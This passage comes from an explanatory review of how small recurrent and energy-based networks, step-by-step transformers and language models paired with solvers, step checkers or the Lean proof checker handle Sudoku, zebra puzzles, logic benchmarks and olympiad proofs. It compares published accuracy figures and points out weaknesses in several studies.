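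In training, CRAM learned to penalize equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, without being given those pairs. All its other penalties stayed at zero, so its energy counts clashes, as in the four-by-four example. To solve a puzzle, CRAM fills the blanks at random and changes one cell at a time to lower the energy. It also makes some random changes so that it doesn't get stuck where changing any one cell would raise the energy.

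CRAM solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme. Hoover and colleagues then skipped the training and set the same penalty for every clash by hand, and this version solved all the puzzles. They conclude that a high score shows only that a network has learned a few rules about pairs of cells, which is why they warn about such benchmarks. CRAM would struggle with ARC-AGI. Even in mazes with more than one route, the solver has to work out something that isn't on the board, such as each cell's distance from the goal, and Hoover and colleagues had to extend CRAM before it could do this.

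Hoover and colleagues also retrained several rival models, including the Energy-Based Reasoner, which scored 99.85%. Its creators, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, say that it finishes easy puzzles in a few steps and continues on hard ones, but in these tests it typically used nearly the same amount of computation for both. It needed about 700 different training puzzles to reach 98% accuracy, while CRAM needed about 30.

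Energy functions are therefore a very efficient way to solve Sudoku, as companies such as Logical Intelligence argue. But because Sudoku can be solved with a single hand-set number, solving it cannot show that a system can reason in general, with or without words.

### The missing comparison

Several of the small networks, including HRM, the lattice model and the Energy-Based Reasoner, are themselves transformers, so comparing them with language models does not test the transformer against a replacement. The small networks repeat their layers, train on the puzzle and can revise a whole grid or list of candidates. They also receive each cell separately, with its position marked, so they don't have to work out the columns from a line of text. Any of these advantages could explain part of their lead. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared their puzzle solver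 mainly with similar networks because, they said, the largest language models differ too much in training data, computation and outside help.

The small networks should be compared with a language model that was trained on the same puzzles and writes out its reasoning. The small Qwen model that solved none of its test puzzles is not a sufficient comparison, because it was trained to write only the answer and so had no way to compute step by step.

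*Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by attaching a small recurrent network to each of five language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The language model reads the puzzle once, and the recurrent network then revises the grid repeatedly. The table gives the scores on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

| Training | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
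|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the answer directly | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Attached network revises the grid once | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Attached network revises it repeatedly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| The same, with practice on selected half-finished grids | 61.9% | 66.0% |

With the smallest language model, repeated revision raised accuracy from 0.5% to 7.2%, and better training raised it to 64.4%. The training method selects half-finished grids that the network can improve at a moderate pace, and also uses guidance from a trained Tiny Recursive Model. The size of the language model made little difference. These results again suggest that repeated computation and suitable training examples help, but Chen, Lu and colleagues did not train any model to reason in text about the same puzzles.

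In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer with 42 million parameters to write out its steps one token at a time. Each token is a move, so 123 means "row 1, column 2, digit 3". The model learned from records of a program that fills in forced digits, guesses when there are none, and goes back when a guess leads to a dead end.

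The small transformer solved 99% of randomly generated nine-by-nine Sudokus without outside tools. Five general language models, three of them reasoning models, had solved none, and Giannoulis and colleagues observed that the reasoning models could not backtrack after a wrong inference. The small transformer also cannot erase a token once it has written it, yet it learned to recover from its mistakes. This is good evidence that the reasoning models failed to backtrack because of their training, not because they generate tokens in order.

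The result is not a full comparison with HRM, for two reasons. Random Sudokus, about 99.8% of which need at most one well-chosen guess, are much easier than those in Sudoku-Extreme. The model could also train on a steady supply of new puzzles, whereas HRM had 1,000 and their variants. Because the model's tokens were move codes, the experiment supports writing out steps but provides no evidence for writing them in sentences.

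*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trained models on the same number of four-by-four Sudokus with and without natural-language reasoning, and scores were generally lower with it. This fits the finding that small models learn arithmetic less well from explanations in words than from equations, and it gives some support to the view that words are the wrong format for this kind of reasoning. The evidence is limited, though, because four-by-four Sudokus need little intermediate work, and the models that reasoned in sentences also had to learn to write them from the same number of puzzles.

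A clean test of whether the medium of reasoning matters would train three copies of one language model on the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, one to reason in sentences, one in move codes and one in hidden states. The small networks learn from finished grids alone, but models that write their steps usually need worked examples, so all three copies should learn from the same worked examples. These would not be hard to produce, because a program like the one Giannoulis and colleagues used could record every move, guess and backtrack both as a code and as a sentence.

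## Language models joined to programs, solvers and proof checkers

A developer can give the rule-bound part of a task to a conventional program without changing the language model's architecture. The model translates the problem into code or logic, and the program computes the answer or checks the steps. This greatly improves accuracy on puzzles with clearly stated rules. Most of the remaining errors come from the translation, where the model has to work out what a sentence means.

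### From a clue to a solution

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, describe a system of this kind for zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and has what. One of their puzzles has four houses in a row. The four residents differ in name, hair colour, height and favourite colour. According to one clue, the tall person lives directly to the left of the person with brown hair. The language model turns this clue into a call to a ready-made function:

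```
clue_property_directly_left_of_property(height@tall, hair-color@brown)
```

Each label includes the category, because a word such as "red" can be a hair colour or a favourite colour. The software then lists every placement that satisfies the clue. There are three here, and the other clues rule out two of them. The solver must pick exactly one placement for each clue, fill every category for every house once, and never give the same attribute to two houses. Mathematicians call this an exact cover problem.

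| Tall person | Brown hair | What follows from the other clues |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | House 2 | Favourite colour in house 1 must be both red and green |
| House 2 | House 3 | Hair in house 3 must be both brown and blonde |
| House 3 | House 4 | The only solution |

The solver found the solution, but the system still got this puzzle wrong. When other software converted the result back into the puzzle's terms, it lost the favourite colour of the person in house 3, probably because that person's favourite colour and hair colour were both red.

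### Programs that do the arithmetic

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), an early version of this approach, had a language model write a short Python program for each problem, which an interpreter then ran. For a problem in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes lines such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost`, and the interpreter calculates that she has $8 left.

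With Codex, a model of that period, the program-writing method solved 72.0% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 65.6% for written reasoning. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a far larger one, it solved 61.2% and written reasoning solved 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model's written steps were nearly the same for the small and large numbers. The model had usually planned the solution correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong.

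Running the code mattered more than writing it. When the model had to write the program and then state the result itself, it solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems. This is not a fair test of code as a medium, because the program names each quantity without giving its value, so the model had to do all the arithmetic in one step at the end. Ordinary words in the code apparently helped the model write correct programs. On two other tasks, removing the comments and replacing the names with random characters made the method less accurate than written reasoning, although names make no difference to an interpreter.

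The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out the method's main weakness, which is that an interpreter doesn't catch mistakes in the translation because it runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one.

### Solvers for logic

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the same division of labour to logic. The model translates the facts and rules into formal notation, without describing how to solve the problem, and a solver makes the deductions. If the solver cannot run the translation, the system falls back on written reasoning. The table gives the results with GPT-4.

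| Test | Written reasoning | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The first two sets contain simple artificial rules. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems in natural-sounding English, and AR-LSAT comes from the American law school admission test. The solver could run only a third of the AR-LSAT translations. Letting GPT-4 retry after seeing the error messages raised the share to 39.8%, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

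On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but about 17% of the answers were wrong. A solver doesn't make mistakes in deduction, so most of the wrong answers must have come from translations that misstated the problem. Pan and colleagues describe one error in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve.

These results don't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of the notation. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by also asking models to reason in formal notation without a solver. It used 200 problems from each of four sets and limited each response to 1,000 tokens. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy.

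| Test | Reasoning in prose | Formal notation, no solver | Formal notation, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 87.1% | 78.4% | 95.0% |
| FOLIO | 74.5% | 64.8% | 76.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 76.6% | 69.8% | 88.7% |

Formal notation alone lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but formal notation with a solver scored higher than prose. If prose were poorly suited to logic, replacing it with symbols should have helped even without a solver. Lack of practice with the notation may explain some of the drop. Jiang and colleagues suspected the same cause in their own results, where prose usually beat even formal versions run by outside programs.

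### Larger and larger zebra puzzles

Skaisgiris and colleagues tested their system on the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic and on 400 larger ones that they generated. They measured a puzzle's size by the number of ways to fill in its grid without regard to the clues. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with and without the solver, and for two other models with the solver.

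| Ways to fill in the grid | Qwen3 alone | Qwen3 with solver | Devstral Small 2 with solver | gpt-oss-20b with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Up to 1 million | 95.7% | 97.5% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Up to 10¹⁰ | 55.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Up to 10¹⁸ | 6.5% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 33.5% |
| Up to 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 52.1% | 66.7% | 94.2% |
| Up to 10⁵⁰ | 0% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 70.6% |

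The solver made a huge difference on the larger puzzles but none on the smallest. A larger grid has more clues, each about as hard to translate as those in a small grid, but the search for a solution grows enormously.

Part of the gap arises because the models working alone could write only 4,096 tokens on the ZebraLogic puzzles. The language models that solved about half of their Sudoku-Extreme puzzles needed several times as many. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, solved 91.7% of the ZebraLogic puzzles without a solver, close to the 97.9% that Devstral solved with one.

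The limit seems to have affected the solver system too. With gpt-oss-20b, the system solved a third of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles but nearly all of the puzzles one size larger, where the limit was 30,720 tokens. The paper is inconsistent about which limit applied to the solver system on ZebraLogic, but running out of tokens is the most likely explanation. A version of Qwen3 trained for long reasoning shows the same pattern. With the solver, it solved 39.4% of ZebraLogic, compared with 95.0% for the version in the table, but it solved 60.3% of the 400 larger puzzles, compared with 46.8% for the version in the table.

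Every zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, so the system can catch some bad translations. If the solver finds no solution, the constraints are too strict, and if it finds several, they are too loose. Either way, the software prompts the model to revise its function calls. This raised Qwen3's ZebraLogic score from 92.7% to 95.0% and left Devstral's unchanged.

Devstral failed on 21 of the 1,000 puzzles. In 18 cases, the step that turns clues into function calls went wrong. The model wrote no calls in six of these and invented or omitted something in ten, and the clue was ambiguous in the other two. In the remaining three cases, the solver found the right answer but the software then lost part of it, as in the puzzle with the red hair. None of the 21 failures came from the search for a solution, so a better search method would not have prevented any of them, whether or not it used natural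 language.

One of the ambiguous clues mentions a person "who has a cat", in a puzzle that lists "cat" under both pets and animals. The model chose the wrong category. Skaisgiris and colleagues report that this made the constraints contradictory, but the calls they list do have a solution, with Arnold's and Eric's pets and animals swapped. Each reading gives exactly one solution, so you cannot tell which reading is correct by counting solutions.

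### Checking one deduction at a time

A system that translates the whole problem at once can fail because of a single bad line. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system that instead checks each deduction as the model makes it. The model writes one claim, such as that Bob's colour is blue. A small program tracks which values are still possible for each person and rejects the claim if it contradicts earlier ones. If the program accepts the claim, it crosses out the values that the claim rules out and fills in any value that is the only one left. A second version also gives hints by naming an undecided item with very few possible values.

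The table shows how many puzzles Claude Haiku solved. The researchers wrote the first set themselves and took the other two from ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT.

| Method | Own puzzles (14) | ZebraLogic (35) | AR-LSAT (15) | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 2 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Written reasoning | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Checked steps | 12 | 28 | 15 | About 6 |
| Checked steps and hints | 14 | 34 | 15 | About 7 |

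Usmanova and colleagues conclude that unchecked contradictions build up in written reasoning until it does worse than an immediate answer. Their conclusion is close to the language hypothesis, but their evidence is weak. Written reasoning solved two fewer puzzles than immediate answering on the first set and two fewer on the last, which could easily be chance.

The scores of zero are also suspicious. The ZebraLogic puzzles in this test were small, and a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters solved 61% of the smallest ones unaided in the study by Skaisgiris and colleagues. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their software failed to read the longer answers of another model, Claude Sonnet, which also scored zero without symbolic checking. A similar fault may have affected Haiku's written reasoning, but it could not have affected the checked versions, because their answers come directly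 from the program's record.

Another experiment counts against the idea that errors accumulate. The researchers tested the checks and the hints separately, running six of their puzzles three times each. The model solved the puzzle in 72% of runs with only the checks and in every run with only the hints. It rarely contradicted itself. When it failed, it had usually got stuck choosing which item to work on next.

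The program also did some of the solving through its hints. It filled in about 60% of the values itself, and two of its hints in the researchers' sample transcript list only one possible value, which gives the answer away. TopoBench's constraint program similarly helped by reporting how many bridges each island still needed. On 35 algebra problems, where such a program could rule out little, checking steps without giving hints lowered the score from 31 to 23.

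Running a small model cost only about a tenth of a cent per puzzle, even with the extra calls and even though each call had to include the whole exchange so far.

### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument without knowing the answer in advance. Lean is a programming language in which people write both mathematical statements and their proofs. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains in the presentation *Lean* that a small core program, the kernel, makes the final check, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or most of Lean's own software.

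Suppose a model must prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In prose, it might call the numbers 2m and 2n and state that their sum is twice a whole number. In Lean, it must give that whole number and prove the equation. If it gives m + n, Lean can verify that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If it gives mn, the equation is false in general, and Lean rejects the proof however persuasive the accompanying text is. The model can make any number of mistakes during its search, as long as none remains in the final proof.

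*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that works this way and reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One part drafts a proof in natural language, breaks it into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one) and translates each lemma into Lean. It then revises its work using Lean's feedback. A second part searches for proofs in Lean itself, and a third is a dedicated geometry solver. The system therefore uses natural language to plan the argument and formal notation to verify it.

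Breaking up a proof also helps human teams. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" that maps all the statements in a formal proof of the prime number theorem and how they depend on each other. Volunteers with a few free hours could each take one statement, because Lean would check their work.

Language models have also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a proof checker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the first competitive systems relied heavily on Lean or geometry software, and that in 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold working entirely in natural language. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* gives the company's score as 35 out of 42. Olympiad proofs are rule-bound tasks, so reasoning in natural language was evidently good enough for most of these problems.

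Formal notation may even have been harder for the models than natural language. *LEAP* (2026) reports results on 60 olympiad-style problems, apparently split into an easier and a harder half. With one attempt at a proof in natural language, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.2% on the easier half and 17.6% on the harder half. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.0% and 3.3% in Lean, even with 128 attempts. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because human experts graded the natural-language proofs, apparently with partial credit. Still, *LEAP* concludes that these models' main difficulty was writing valid Lean, not doing the mathematics.

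A proof checker doesn't remove the translation problem either. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original question, which is much less work than checking the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation of a set of OpenAI results had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

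### Whether using a solver counts as reasoning

Pathway objects that a model running a Sudoku program has escaped the game instead of understanding it. Wang, Wei and colleagues similarly worry that handing the deductions to a solver may bypass the model's own reasoning without improving it. This is a fair objection to some uses of the scores. Devstral's 97.9% does not measure how well it could solve zebra puzzles in words, and Logical Intelligence had a good reason to switch off code execution if it wanted to compare how systems reason unaided.

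But someone who needs a staff rota or a proof usually cares whether it is correct, not which component worked it out. A correctly built solver's answer is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints it received. Even the best small networks offer no such guarantee, however accurate they were on past puzzles. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover the model's translation of the problem into constraints, so a user who can't read the constraints still has to trust that translation.

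Translation also requires understanding, contrary to the objection. A model has to work out what a clue means to turn it into the right constraint, and Devstral went wrong most often at this step. These hybrids also meet LeCun's demand that one component should propose solutions and another should check them, although the model still proposes them in tokens.

### Rules that are vague or unstated

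A solver can't help until someone has stated the rules. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player must work out how a game behaves before it can translate the rules for a solver.

Some problems leave out facts that any reader would supply. If a problem states that every mammal in a shelter needs a vaccine and that Rex is a dog, a solver can't conclude that Rex needs one, because its input doesn't state that dogs are mammals. The system built by Wang, Wei and colleagues looks for a single missing fact that would settle the question, then uses the language model to judge whether the problem or common sense supports it. If the translated facts contradict each other, the system drops the ones in which the model had the least confidence.

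These methods raised GPT-5.4's accuracy over written reasoning by only 3.6 points on FOLIO, whose problems often rely on unstated common knowledge, compared with 11.5 points on ProofWriter. With a smaller Qwen model, the system abandoned translation for more than half of the FOLIO problems and used written reasoning instead. It got 59% of those problems right, compared with 80% of the problems the solver handled, so the problems that were hard to translate were probably also harder to solve in prose.

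Vague rules are even harder, because no missing fact would settle what they mean. A hospital might ask for a rota in which nobody works too many nights in a row. A model could translate that as a limit of three nights or five, and a solver would enforce either limit correctly, but only the hospital can decide which one it meant.
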